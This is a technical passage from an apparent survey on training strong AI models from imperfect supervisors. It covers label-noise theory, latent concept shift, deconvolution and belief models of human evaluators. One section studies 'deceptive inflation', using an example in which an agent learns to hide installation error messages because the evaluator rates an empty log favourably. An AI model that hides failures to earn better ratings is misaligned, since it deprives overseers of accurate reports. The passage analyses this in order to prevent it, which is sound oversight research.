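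The running example showed that varying difficulty breaks this model. It can distort the ranking even without any hard questions. The supervisor might say yes 88% of the time to an easy question whose answer has a 90% chance of being yes, but only 80% of the time to a medium question whose answer is certainly yes. The easy question would then rank higher, even though its answer is less likely to be yes.

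The ranking can still be good when the model fails. Suppose half of the questions at each level of difficulty are truly yes. In order of how often the supervisor says yes, they are:

| Questions | Share of all questions | Supervisor says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, true answer yes | 25% | 98% |
| Medium, true answer yes | 20% | 80% |
| Hard, true answer no | 5% | 60% |
| Hard, true answer yes | 5% | 40% |
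| Medium, true answer no | 20% | 20% |
| Easy, true answer no | 25% | 2% |

A pair is in the wrong order only when both questions are hard. A random yes and a random no are both hard 1% of the time, so the AUC is 99%, even though a student that copies the most frequent answers is wrong on 10% of questions. An audit of the top 45% would find only true positives, but the next 5% would all be mistakes, and among hard questions alone the ranking is exactly backwards. A ranking criterion is therefore useful for picking out the clearest cases, but not for judging the hard ones.

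### How many true labels a supervisor's label is worth

Cai and Wei allow difficulty to vary, but they require the supervisor's most likely answer to be correct on every problem. Their model permits accuracies of 98% and 80% for equally certain answers, which Scott's does not, but it excludes the reviewers who miss most faults, whom Scott's permits.

They measure the quality of the supervisor's labels by a relative signal exponent, γ. For some constant C, every problem must satisfy

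|s(x) − ½| ≥ C |t(x) − ½|^γ.

The left side is the supervisor's distance from a coin flip, and |t(x) − ½| is the same distance for the truth. A larger γ allows the supervisor's signal to fade faster on close calls. With C = 1 and γ = 2, if the true answer is yes with probability 0.9, the supervisor must say yes at least 66% of the time. If that probability is 0.6, the minimum is 51%. Distinguishing 51% from a coin flip takes about a hundred times as many labels as distinguishing 60% from one.

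Three other quantities affect how quickly a student can learn. The number of features is d. The smoothness β, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the true probabilities are for similar problems. The margin parameter α is larger when fewer problems are close calls. With n_S supervisor labels and n_Y true labels, the best achievable excess risk in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

(n_S^((2β + d) ÷ (2γβ + d)) + n_Y)^(−β(1 + α) ÷ (2β + d)).

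The expression in the first bracket acts as a sample size. If β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 2, the exponent on n_S is 4 ÷ 6, or two thirds, so a million supervisor labels count as about 10,000 true ones, up to constants. Ten times as many supervisor labels would count as only 4.6 times as many true ones. Adding 1,000 true labels to the million supervisor labels would make little difference, and if there were 100,000 true labels, the supervisor labels would hardly matter.

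If γ = 1, a supervisor's label and a true label are equally informative up to constants. If γ is below 1, the supervisor's label is more informative, which can happen because a "true label" in this model is itself a random draw. When the answer is yes with probability 0.6, the true label is no 40% of the time, so a label from an expert who reliably names the more probable answer is more informative.

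With no true labels, the excess risk still falls to zero as n_S grows. Cai and Wei also built a classifier that nearly achieves the best rate without needing β, γ or α as inputs. To answer a new problem, it counts the labels of the most similar training problem, then the two most similar, and so on, stopping when the vote is too lopsided to be chance.

The rate depends heavily on the number of features. With 20 features instead of 2, the million supervisor labels would count as about 316,000 true ones, but true labels would also be much less useful. If α = 1, ten times as many true labels reduce the excess risk by 68% with 2 features and by only 19% with 20. A language model's inputs have far more than 20 features, so any practical success has to come from structure that this theory leaves out, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

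Cai and Wei assume that the true rule is smooth but do not assume that the supervisor's rule is. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, showed that a smooth supervisor can be easier to learn from, because a student can average labels over a wider range of similar problems. With d = 2, γ = 2, α = 1 and a rough true rule (β = ¼), a supervisor's rule of smoothness 1 improves the rate from n_S^(−1/6) to n_S^(−1/4). For a million labels, the rate falls from about 0.10 to about 0.03, ignoring constants. In the earlier case with β = 1, this smoothness in the supervisor's rule does not change the rate.

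### Relative signal strength

A supervisor who is wrong more often than right on even a few problems violates Cai and Wei's assumption, and their guarantee no longer applies. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, replaced this all-or-nothing condition with a measure that can differ from problem to problem. For yes-or-no problems, the relative signal strength is

M(x) = max{(s(x) − ½) ÷ (t(x) − ½), 0}.

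It is above zero where the supervisor's most probable answer is also the most probable true answer, and zero where the two differ. For the running example, take questions whose true answer is yes, so that t(x) − ½ = 0.5:

| Difficulty | Share of questions | s(x) − ½ | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 10% | −0.10 | 0 |

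The strengths are the same for questions whose true answer is no.

With more than two possible answers, the strength depends on how the supervisor's errors are spread. Let i be the supervisor's most probable answer. For each other answer j, divide i's lead over j in the supervisor's labels by the lead over j of the most probable true answer. The strength is the smallest of these ratios, or zero if i is not a most probable true answer. Suppose a supervisor picks the right answer to a four-way multiple-choice question 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time. The strength is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and enough labels will reveal the right answer. If the supervisor instead picks one of the wrong answers 50% of the time, the strength is zero, even though the supervisor is still right 40% of the time.

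When the true answers are certain, the right answer therefore only needs to be the single most common one the supervisor gives on each problem. With ten possible answers, a supervisor can be wrong nearly 90% of the time and still meet this condition. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the prediction by randomly replacing the labels of handwritten digits. Test accuracy stayed near its best level until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then collapsed.

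When the true answer is uncertain, a smaller error rate can change the most probable label. Suppose the true answer is yes with probability 0.6, and the supervisor mislabels 30% of yeses but no noes. The supervisor then says yes only 42% of the time, so the most probable label changes from yes to no. Zhu and colleagues proved that the most probable answer stays the same for all true probabilities only if the supervisor has the same error rate whichever answer is true and is equally likely to give each wrong answer.

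Relative signal strength converts a student's performance on the supervisor's labels into a guarantee about the truth. For any classifier h and any κ above zero,

excess risk of h against the truth ≤ P(M(X) ≤ κ) + (excess risk of h against the supervisor's labels) ÷ κ.

The proof bounds the excess error on each problem separately. Choosing the less probable answer adds |2t(x) − 1| to the expected error against the truth and |2s(x) − 1| to the expected error against the labels. Where the truth and the labels have the same most probable answer, the excess against the labels is M(x) times the excess against the truth. So on problems with strength M(x) above κ, the excess against the truth is at most the excess against the labels divided by κ. On each remaining problem, the excess against the truth is at most 1, which gives the first term.

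In the running example, κ can be anything below 0.60, and the first term is then 0.10. The lowest possible rate of disagreement with fresh supervisor labels is 13%. A student that disagrees with 13.6% of them is guaranteed to get at most 0.10 + 0.006 ÷ 0.60, or 11%, of questions wrong. A student that copies the supervisor's most frequent answers, except on one medium question in 40, reaches this limit exactly, disagreeing with 13.6% of the labels and getting 11% of questions wrong.

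### Why ignoring the errors is nearly optimal

The obvious way to train on noisy labels is to pretend they are correct and choose the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them. Zhu and colleagues bounded the result. Let ε be the share of problems with a strength of κ or less, V the complexity of the set of available classifiers, and n the number of supervisor labels. If the set contains the supervisor's Bayes classifier, the expected excess risk against the truth is at most

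ε + (1 ÷ κ) √(V ÷ n),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the second term. More labels shrink that term toward zero but leave ε unchanged. In the running example, ε is 0.10, which is the error rate of a student that has learned the supervisor's most frequent answer to every question.

They also proved that no other method does much better in the worst case. With K possible answers, any learning rule that sees only the supervisor's labels has, on some problem distribution with the same ε and κ, an expected excess risk of at least

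(1 − 1 ÷ K) ε + (a constant) × (1 ÷ κ) √(1 ÷ n).

The first term comes from a construction in which one problem has probability ε and the supervisor always gives it the same answer. The true answer to that problem is drawn at random from the K possibilities. The labels are the same whatever the draw, so no method can do better than guessing, which is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

For yes-or-no questions with ε = 0.10, the floor is 0.05. It arises because the running example's labels could also come from a second world, in which the answers to the hard questions are reversed and the supervisor is right about them 60% of the time. A student that follows the labels is wrong on 10% of questions in the first world and none in the second, while one that guesses on the hard questions is wrong on 5% in both. The labels are the same in both worlds, so a method that does better than guessing in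 one does worse in the other. A student that already knew the answers would still get none of the running example's questions wrong.

Ignoring the errors is nearly optimal only in this limited sense. With yes-or-no questions, the irreducible error can be twice the floor, and the gap narrows as the number of possible answers grows. The comparison also covers every truth consistent with ε and κ, including ones a well-informed student would find absurd. A pretrained student may have good reason to prefer one world to the other, but the theorem does not account for that information.

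The size of ε also depends on how much detail the student can use. If the supervisor is a fixed model that gives each question a single answer, the strength for each question is either 1 or 0. In the running example, ε rises to 0.15, and a student that can memorize every answer will reproduce every error. But fixed errors can act as noise if the student cannot represent the pattern behind them. A simpler student may be unable to distinguish the easy questions the supervisor gets right from the few it gets wrong, so the mistakes look to it like a 2% chance of error on every easy question.

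Zhu and colleagues' practical advice fits this explanation. They note that large neural networks often overfit when trained directly on noisy labels, so they recommend extracting features with a network pretrained without those labels, then fitting a simple classifier to the features. They tested this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten categories, labeled by people. In the noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, but a logistic regression on features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for the best specialized method. On a version with 100 categories, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best specialized method they compared.

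They also estimated the relative signal strength of the 40%-wrong labels by comparing a classifier trained on them with one trained on the correct labels. The annotators' most probable label seemed to be wrong for at most 4% of the images, so ε can be very small even when the error rate is high. However, these photographs show everyday things like cats and trucks, which people can usually recognize when they take care. Errors on problems too hard for the supervisor may be less random, and models in which the supervisor reasons from mistaken concepts predict this.

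### What other information would help

A student that knew which questions were hard could guess on them and follow the labels on the rest, which would cut its worst-case error from 0.10 to 0.05. Zhu and colleagues call this knowledge unrealistic, but the student may be able to get part of it. Collecting several labels for each question shows where a supervisor is inconsistent. In the running example, though, these labels would show 60% agreement on every hard question but not whether the majority was right.

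A student that knows the direction of the supervisor's errors can do better than one that only gives unreliable labels less weight. If it knew that the supervisor was usually wrong on hard yes-or-no questions, it could reverse the most frequent answer to each and get them all right. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) studies supervisors whose labels are systematically reversed. Flipping the labels produced an accurate classifier, but a standard method, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, did far worse if it kept the original labels, however it weighted them. When there were at least twice as many supervisor labels as true ones, its worst-case excess risk was exponentially larger than the best possible. Reversal is less useful when there are more than two possible answers, because knowing that the most frequent answer is wrong does not tell the student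 which of the others is right.

True labels can settle the matter even if they are a minority. Chen and Feng treat the label that a combined training set favors as the outcome of a weighted vote. Suppose true labels and supervisor labels cover the same mix of questions, and the supervisor's labels have a share u of the total weight. On hard questions, the weighted share of correct labels is

(1 − u) × 1 + u × 0.40 = 1 − 0.60u,

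which is above one half if u is below 0.83. So if true labels have more than a sixth of the weight, the most probable label is correct on every question in the running example. They need not be a sixth of the labels, because developers can weight each one more heavily. But if a few true labels carry much of the weight, chance variation in those few matters more, as with importance weighting.

A few true labels can also correct a supervisor whose decision boundary is in the wrong place. The method in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* first trains a classifier on the plentiful source labels. It then shifts or rotates the boundary, using half of the true labels to estimate the few parameters needed. It uses the other half to choose between the adjusted classifier, the original, and one trained on true labels alone, which limits the damage if the supervisor's boundary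 was not a useful starting point.

### When more labels stop helping

When the supervisor's most probable answer is sometimes wrong, more labels can make a student less accurate overall, even after a long period of improvement. Suppose the student in the running example collects several fresh labels for each question and gives the majority answer:

| Labels per question | Easy | Medium | Hard | All questions |
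|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 89.3% |
| 13 | 100% | 99.3% | 22.9% | 92.0% |
| 101 | 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 90.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

Accuracy on hard questions falls from the start. At first, gains on medium questions outweigh this loss, so overall accuracy rises until it peaks at 13 labels per question. After that, little is left to gain on medium questions, and the student only becomes more consistent in its mistakes.

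Labels that are accurate just over half the time create a different problem, because learning from them takes far more labels. On a yes-or-no question with a certain answer, 51% accuracy gives a strength of 0.02. In the bound above, the number of labels needed grows with 1 ÷ κ², so relying on such questions takes 900 times as many labels as relying on questions with a strength of 0.60. If accuracy declines gradually with difficulty, it will be just above 50% on some questions. Zhu and colleagues showed that their method still learns these eventually, but more slowly. When the share of questions with a positive strength below κ is proportional to κ, the excess risk above the irreducible part shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

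Nguyen and colleagues found a sharp threshold for linear regression, where the student predicts a number. Let b be the vector of coefficients in the training labels and b* the vector in use. The features are independent and have equal variance, and the student uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. With no data, it predicts zero for everything and its squared error is |b*|². With unlimited data, it learns b exactly and its squared error is |b − b*|². The second error is smaller only if

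b · b* > ½ |b|².

More data always helps above this threshold and, if the penalty is the best one for the training distribution, always hurts below it. Surprisingly, the threshold does not depend on how much random noise the labels contain.

Suppose, for instance, that the true quality of an essay depends only on its accuracy, with a coefficient of 1. Raters give accuracy the same coefficient but also reward length. If a student starts by predicting zero, unlimited ratings reduce its squared error from 1 to 0.25 when the raters' coefficient for length is 0.5, but increase it from 1 to 4 when the coefficient is 2. The ratings help only if that coefficient is below 1. A pretrained student starts with some ability, so its results should be compared with what it could already do. The better its starting point, the more accurate the raters have to be to improve it.

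When some features vary more than others, a student learns the effects of the high-variance features first, so the effect of adding data can change direction. If the raters' bias concerns low-variance features, more data can help at first and then hurt, much as in the table above. If there is a strong bias in high-variance features, more data can hurt at first and then help. Nguyen and colleagues saw similar patterns in settings the linear theory doesn't cover. Transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in their prompt did worse with longer prompts when the rule for the final question was different enough from the rule in the examples. In an image classification experiment, Nguyen and colleagues scrambled some features in the test images so that they no longer predicted the label. When few useful features remained, training on more images lowered test accuracy.

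Labels can also stop helping because of uncertainty about how the supervisor's rule relates to the truth. Chen and Feng analyzed a class of problems in which the supervisor's decision boundary may tilt away from the true one by up to τ. If g is the strength of the part of the supervisor's signal that points in the right direction, then n_S supervisor labels and n_Y true ones are together worth about

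n_Y + g² ÷ (1 ÷ n_S + τ²)

true labels, up to constants. With g = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the first 400 supervisor labels count as 50 true ones. A million count as just under 100, and no number can count as more. At that point the student knows the supervisor's rule almost perfectly, but several true rules are compatible with it. This is much less encouraging than Cai and Wei's result, in which a million labels could be worth 10,000 and the value kept growing. The difference comes from their assumption that the supervisor's boundary is already in the right place.

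True labels can show how far to trust the supervisor. Chen and Feng's procedure uses some true labels, along with the supervisor's labels, to propose a classifier. It then checks the classifier on other true labels and falls back on true labels alone if the check fails. The procedure comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate without knowing g or τ. If the supervisor is misleading, the procedure can do worse than training on true labels alone, but by at most a similar factor.

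## The case for treating the supervisor as systematically mistaken

Some of a supervisor's errors are slips, as when a tired reviewer misreads a line, while others come from a false belief. For example, reviewers who have learned that encrypted data is safe may approve a program that encrypts its passwords but stores the key in the same folder. Slips average out over many labels, but a false belief produces the same wrong answer every time, and people with similar training often share the belief.

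Suppose 60 out of 100 reviewers approve this program. A student that assumes each reviewer is independently right 60% of the time will multiply its odds that the program is secure by 1.5 for every approval and divide them by 1.5 for every rejection. If it starts from even odds, six approvals and four rejections raise the odds to 2.25 to 1, and all 100 verdicts raise them to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favor of the wrong answer.

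The verdicts would look the same if the program were secure in an unusual way that 40 reviewers had missed, just as the two worlds in the running example produced identical labels. Ratings are also ambiguous because someone who praises flawed code may have missed the flaw or may not mind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a person's values and way of choosing cannot be learned together without further assumptions. A model of a mistaken supervisor must therefore assume something about the source of the mistakes. One approach assumes that the supervisor is attempting the right task but doing it badly, and another that the supervisor has the right goals but is wrong about the facts.

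### The right task, done badly

The 2025 model by Somerstep and colleagues starts from the idea that a language model has learned many ways of answering, such as different personas or styles of explanation. Each is a "latent concept", meaning that it affects the answers but nobody observes it directly. Ideal training would change how often the strong model uses each concept, but not how well it answers when using one. For a question x, an answer y and a concept k,

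P_before(y | x) = Σ_k P_before(k | x) P(y | x, k), and

P_ideal(y | x) = Σ_k P_ideal(k | x) P(y | x, k).

Only the first factor in each sum changes, hence the name latent concept shift. The supervisor uses the concepts in the right proportions but answers less well within each one.

| Quantity | What developers observe | What changes between the strong model before training and the ideal |
|---|---|---|
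| Questions | All of them | Nothing |
| Concepts | None of them | How often each occurs |
| Strong model's answers | Only those from before training | Nothing, for a given concept |
| Supervisor's answers | Those for the new task, and sometimes earlier ones | The answers given under each concept |

The last row allows for imperfections in how the supervisor itself learned the task.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a weak model, Falcon-7B, teaches GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon named John Wayne, in a pirate's voice. The right answer is Paul Newman, so GPT-3.5 should copy Falcon's persona without copying its factual errors.

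Here is how different training methods would do with unlimited data, using invented figures:

| Source of answers | Talks like a pirate | Gets the facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 5% | 95% |
| Supervisor | 100% | 60% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's answers | 100% | 60% |
| Student trained on refined answers | 90% | 95% |
| Ideal student | 100% | 95% |

Training the strong model directly on the supervisor's answers teaches it the supervisor's factual errors. Developers can mix in the strong model's own earlier answers, but those use the wrong persona, so the model learns a compromise between two flawed ways of answering. Somerstep and colleagues proved, for a regression version of the theoretical model, that this mixed method is generally inconsistent, meaning that its error does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

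Refinement uses the supervisor's answers only as hints. Developers show the strong model some of them as examples, ask it to write new answers, and train on those. In the 2024 paper, GPT-3.5 picked up the persona from such examples and correctly named Paul Newman. But the strong model has to infer the concept from imperfect examples, and sometimes it infers the wrong one:

P_refined(k | x) = Σ_j P_ideal(j | x) × P(strong model infers k when the concept is j).

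In the table, the strong model recognizes the pirate persona 90% of the time, so 10% of the refined answers are in an ordinary voice. If the ideal were a mixture of 70% pirate and 30% ordinary answers, and the strong model recognized each correctly 90% of the time, the refined answers would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% pirate. With more refined answers, the pirate share would converge to 66% instead of 70%. Refinement is therefore also inconsistent, unless the strong model identifies the concepts without error.

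### Recovering the target by deconvolution

The same paper describes a procedure that is consistent. The authors call it deconvolution-based, because it separates a mixture into its components and then recombines them:

1. Use data from before training to estimate how the strong model answers under each concept, and how the supervisor does.
2. Use the supervisor's answers on the new task to estimate how often each concept occurs there, and how the supervisor now answers under it.
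3. Match each concept in the new task to the earlier concept under which the supervisor's answers were most similar.
4. Combine the concept frequencies from the new task with the strong model's own way of answering under each concept.

The supervisor's answers determine which concepts the student uses and how often, but the student never copies the content of those answers. In the example, the procedure would find that the supervisor always uses the pirate persona and would pair that persona with the strong model's facts.

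The procedure requires strong assumptions. The strong model must already be able to answer ideally under every concept that the task needs. The developers must know the mathematical form of the answer distributions, and different sets of concepts must not be able to produce the same data. For the matching step, the supervisor's answers under a concept may change between the two datasets, but they must stay clearly closer to their earlier version than to any other concept. Even then, learning can be slow. For one class of regression models, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks like n^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smaller dataset. Halving the bound therefore takes about 256 times as much data. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure "idealized" and warn that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They developed it to show that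 current methods can be improved.

They tried a rough version on the persona task. They grouped the strong model's answers into clusters, found the cluster most similar to the supervisor's answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The student adopted the persona without losing accuracy, whereas direct training reduced accuracy and refinement only partly transferred the persona. The task is an easy case for the theory because a pirate's voice is easy to distinguish from a factual error.

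A supervisor who checks proofs badly is a harder case. A strong model may have learned one concept of whether a proof is valid and another of whether a person would accept it. The second concept, the human simulator described earlier, fits a mistaken supervisor's verdicts better. If developers have no earlier answers from the supervisor, the paper suggests matching the supervisor's answers to the strong model's own concepts, but this could select the simulator rather than the concept of validity.

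### What changed from the 2024 framework

The 2024 framework is a special case in which every concept is a linear regression and the task uses only one of them. Its advantage is that it separates slips from systematic error explicitly. A "noisy" supervisor has the right coefficients but adds random error to each answer, while a "biased" supervisor has the wrong coefficients. Direct training on a noisy supervisor's labels is unbiased, though it needs more data than training on true labels would. For a biased supervisor, Somerstep and colleagues proved that the expected squared error is at least

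(ε_S² + η² ε_0²) ÷ (1 + η)²,

leaving out a further term that is never negative. Here ε_S² is the supervisor's squared bias, ε_0² is the student's squared bias before training, and η is how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. If both squared biases are 1, no choice of η brings this below 0.5.

Experiments with GPT-4o-mini, using Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, showed a similar compromise. GPT-4o graded the students' answers to questions from a truthfulness benchmark, scoring them out of 10 for content and for pirate style. Training through an intermediate model gave 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style. Adding the strong model's own answers to the training data gave 7.9 for content but only 2.4 for style. Refinement gave 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style.

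In the 2024 theory, refinement also works in the limit, because the chance of inferring the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, even if the supervisor is biased. The speed depends on the overlap between the supervisor's coefficients and the correct ones. Halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. This result assumes that the task has a single concept and that the supervisor's bias never makes its answers look like those of another concept. The 2025 model allows mixtures of concepts, concepts that depend on the question, and answer distributions other than linear regressions. Under these conditions, refinement can leave an error that more data will not remove.

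### The right goals, applied to the wrong facts

The other approach models the supervisor's beliefs directly. In the framework of Lang and colleagues, an AI agent does something, h, and a human evaluator sees only an observation of it, o. The true value of what happened is G(h), and B(h | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to h after seeing o. The evaluator's judgment is the average value under those beliefs:

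judgment(o) = Σ_h B(h | o) G(h).

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats the evaluator's judgment as if they had seen everything, so it rewards whatever makes what the evaluator sees look good.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. In this illustration with invented values, a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −9 and no attempt 0. An attempt succeeds half the time, so its average value is 0.5 if the agent leaves errors visible and −1.5 if it hides them. When the log is empty, the evaluator sees a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, and so values the empty log at −0.9. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 2.55, and training will favor it. Leaving errors visible looks better only if the evaluator puts the chance that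 an empty log means a hidden failure above about 56%.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better than one following the best policy because the evaluator overestimates it more. They call it overjustification when an agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by producing long logs that nobody wants. They proved that if the observation depends only on what happened, without any randomness, an agent that looks as good as possible but is not the best must show at least one of these faults compared with a best agent that does not look best.

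If developers know the evaluator's beliefs, they can instead search for a G that explains the judgments. The feedback determines G up to an added constant, which does not affect which behavior is best, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

The set im Γ contains every G that some reward function could produce, and ker B contains every change to G that leaves all the evaluator's judgments the same. The condition therefore requires that any change to the agent's goals would change the feedback. The installation example fails this condition because a success looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent hid errors. The feedback depends only on the average value of the two kinds of success, so a G that gives an enormous reward for success with errors hidden could fit equally well.

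In four small simulations, standard training always produced a suboptimal agent, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced an optimal agent in three of the four. The authors attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous according to their theory.

### A reviewer who misses a vulnerability

People do not hold probabilities over everything a complex system might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program runs or has a security flaw. Let λ(h) be the list of features that h really has, ε(o) the features that the evaluator believes are present, and R the value that the evaluator places on each feature. Then

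true value = λ(h) · R, and feedback = ε(o) · R.

A human belief model consists of the set of features, the functions λ and ε, and any known restrictions on R. Developers know all of these but must infer R itself.

Here is a smaller version of one of their examples, with invented ratings. Programs A and B both run correctly but have a vulnerability, which the reviewer notices only in A.

| Program | True features | Features the reviewer believes are present | Rating |
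|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, vulnerable | Works, vulnerable | −2 |
| B | Works, vulnerable | Works | +1 |

Program B's rating shows that the reviewer values working code at +1. Given that, program A's rating shows that the reviewer values a vulnerability at −3. Program B has a vulnerability that the reviewer missed, so its true value is 1 − 3 = −2. A student that treated the ratings as correct would learn that program B was good, and adding reviewers with the same blind spot would only reinforce the error. The belief model gets the right answer even though the relative signal strength on program B is zero.

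This works only because of program A. Without it, none of the ratings would depend on the value of a vulnerability, so a value of +3 would fit them as well as −3. The student might then learn to write vulnerable code on purpose.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity. It is enough that the true features of everything the AI might do can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believes:

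λ(h) = Σ_o z(h, o) ε(o), for some weights z(h, o).

If nothing is known about R in advance, this condition is also necessary. Here, the features the reviewer sees in program A are the ones program B actually has. More generally, the evaluator can make many mistakes, but they must sometimes recognize each harmful feature that could occur.

Belief models also describe the other training designs in the same terms. Training on easy problems restricts the feedback to cases where ε = λ, so it succeeds if the features of hard problems are weighted sums of those in easy ones. Ordinary training on a weak supervisor's labels assumes ε = λ everywhere, even where this is false, so the student learns the supervisor's judgments instead of the truth unless its existing tendencies steer it toward the truth.

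### When the mistakes change

A model of someone's mistakes is useful only while they keep making the same ones. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* uses the term "supervision drift" for a change in the labeling rule between contexts, and such a change can make the model fail. The term makes clear that the supervisor's labels may change while the truth stays the same, which "concept drift" can obscure. For example, a belief model fitted to reviewers last year may be wrong about reviewers who have since learned of a new kind of attack. The matching condition in the deconvolution procedure is in effect a limit on supervision drift within each concept.

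The paper's evidence comes from gene-silencing experiments, where the researchers inferred labels indirectly from gene activity. Ridge regression predicted the labels with a rank correlation of 0.44 when it was tested on the same cell line and time point it was trained on. The correlation was 0.40 when it was trained on another cell line, but only 0.01 when it was tested at a later time point. Because the researchers kept the labels fixed and changed only the measured features, the experiment shows that the relationship between inputs and labels can break down, but not that a supervisor's beliefs changed.

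Their proposed warning sign does not require true labels. They compared which features were associated with the labels in each context and found that these associations were fairly stable between cell lines but changed sharply over time. Developers could make the same comparison between batches of a supervisor's labels. It would not detect a misconception the supervisor held throughout, because that would not make the associations change between batches.

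### Where a belief model comes from

One objection is that developers can learn what a supervisor gets wrong only by comparing its answers with the truth. In the example above, somebody had to know that program B was vulnerable. Correct answers are mostly available for easy problems, where the supervisor makes few mistakes. Extending the belief model from these to hard problems is then another case of covariate shift, except that the rule being extended describes the supervisor's errors.

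One reply is that the model can be approximate. Lang and colleagues proved that if knowing the beliefs exactly would determine G, small errors in B cause only small errors in G. The size of the errors in G depends on how clearly the feedback reveals each part of G. Suppose the developers assume that the reviewer's suspicion of the vulnerability in program B had a strength of 0, when it was actually 0.1. The correct value of a vulnerability is then −3.33, close to the developers' estimate of −3. But if the reviewer had barely noticed the vulnerability in program A either, an equally small error could change the estimate severalfold.

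Developers can also use a broader belief model that includes the true one. Lang and Forré say that one belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the other can. If the covering model is complete, it gives the right answer even though the developers don't know exactly what the evaluator believes. However, a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so developers need more varied feedback or more prior knowledge about what people value.

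To build such a model, Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal activations as features. Developers would produce one set of activations from the full record of what the AI did. They would produce a second set meant to reflect the evaluator's understanding, perhaps by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They would then fit a linear function that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the second set, and apply that function to the first.

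The authors call the imitation of the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can give the answer a mistaken person would give while still representing the true answer internally. If it does, the second set of activations will not contain the evaluator's mistake, so the method will have little to correct. The proposal also assumes that the model represents the relevant truths in a form that a linear function can use. For a yes-or-no question about whether a proof is valid, obtaining such a representation is most of the problem. Belief models are more useful when the AI already represents the facts and developers need to find out what people want.

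The objection is weaker when evaluators are mistaken because they lack information, not because they fail to understand it. Developers then know what the evaluators did not see, and can train a reward model on the same limited view, then apply it to the full record. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining easy-to-collect judgments based on partial information with a few harder-to-collect ones based on full information. Labels from several supervisors who miss different things may also help.

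Developers may not need a belief model that works on every problem. Lang and Forré propose training only on feedback where that model describes the evaluator's beliefs correctly. That feedback should cover all the easy problems, where those beliefs are true, and some harder ones where the evaluator is wrong in a way developers understand.

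## The case for keeping only reliable labels

Modeling the supervisor's mistakes takes a lot of knowledge. A simpler proposal is to discard the labels that are probably wrong and train on the rest. If every remaining label is correct, the student learns from the true rule, and only the mix of problems is distorted.

Let K = 1 again mean that the filter keeps an example. Filtering turns concept shift into covariate shift when the labels it keeps follow the true rule:

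P(S = y | x, K = 1) = P(Y = y | x) for every problem x that the filter can keep.

This holds whenever every retained label is correct and, for any given problem, the filter's decision does not depend on the true label. The first condition lets us replace S with Y on the left side, and the second lets us drop K = 1.

The second condition holds automatically if each problem has one certain answer, as in the running example. It matters when problems that look the same can have different answers. Suppose that 60% of the programs that trigger a certain warning are faulty. A filter discards every wrong verdict and keeps 90% of the sound programs but only 30% of the faulty ones, perhaps because faults are harder to confirm. Faulty programs then make up 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.36), or one third, of the retained set. A student trained on this set learns that the warning is usually a false alarm, even though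 every retained label is correct.

### Distilled examples

*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) calls an example "distilled" if its label is the one that the Bayes classifier for the true labels would give. This label can differ from the correct one. For the programs above, the distilled label is always "faulty", even though 40% of them are sound. The paper proves that if the distilled examples have the same support as the problems in use, their Bayes classifier is also the one for the true labels. A student with enough such examples can therefore learn the best possible classifier.

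To find such examples, developers need to know how often the supervisor could be wrong. Let ρ₊(x) be the probability that the supervisor says no when the true answer is yes, and ρ₋(x) the probability that they say yes when it is no. If r₊ and r₋ are upper bounds on these error rates, then

- the distilled label is yes if s(x) > (1 + r₋) ÷ 2, and
- the distilled label is no if s(x) < (1 − r₊) ÷ 2.

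The proof needs only an identity that Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, also use:

s(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) t(x) + ρ₋(x)(1 − t(x)).

The last term cannot be negative, so s(x) is at least (1 − ρ₊(x)) t(x). If s(x) is below (1 − r₊) ÷ 2, then t(x) is below one half, and the true answer is more likely to be "no". The same argument with "yes" and "no" swapped gives the other threshold.

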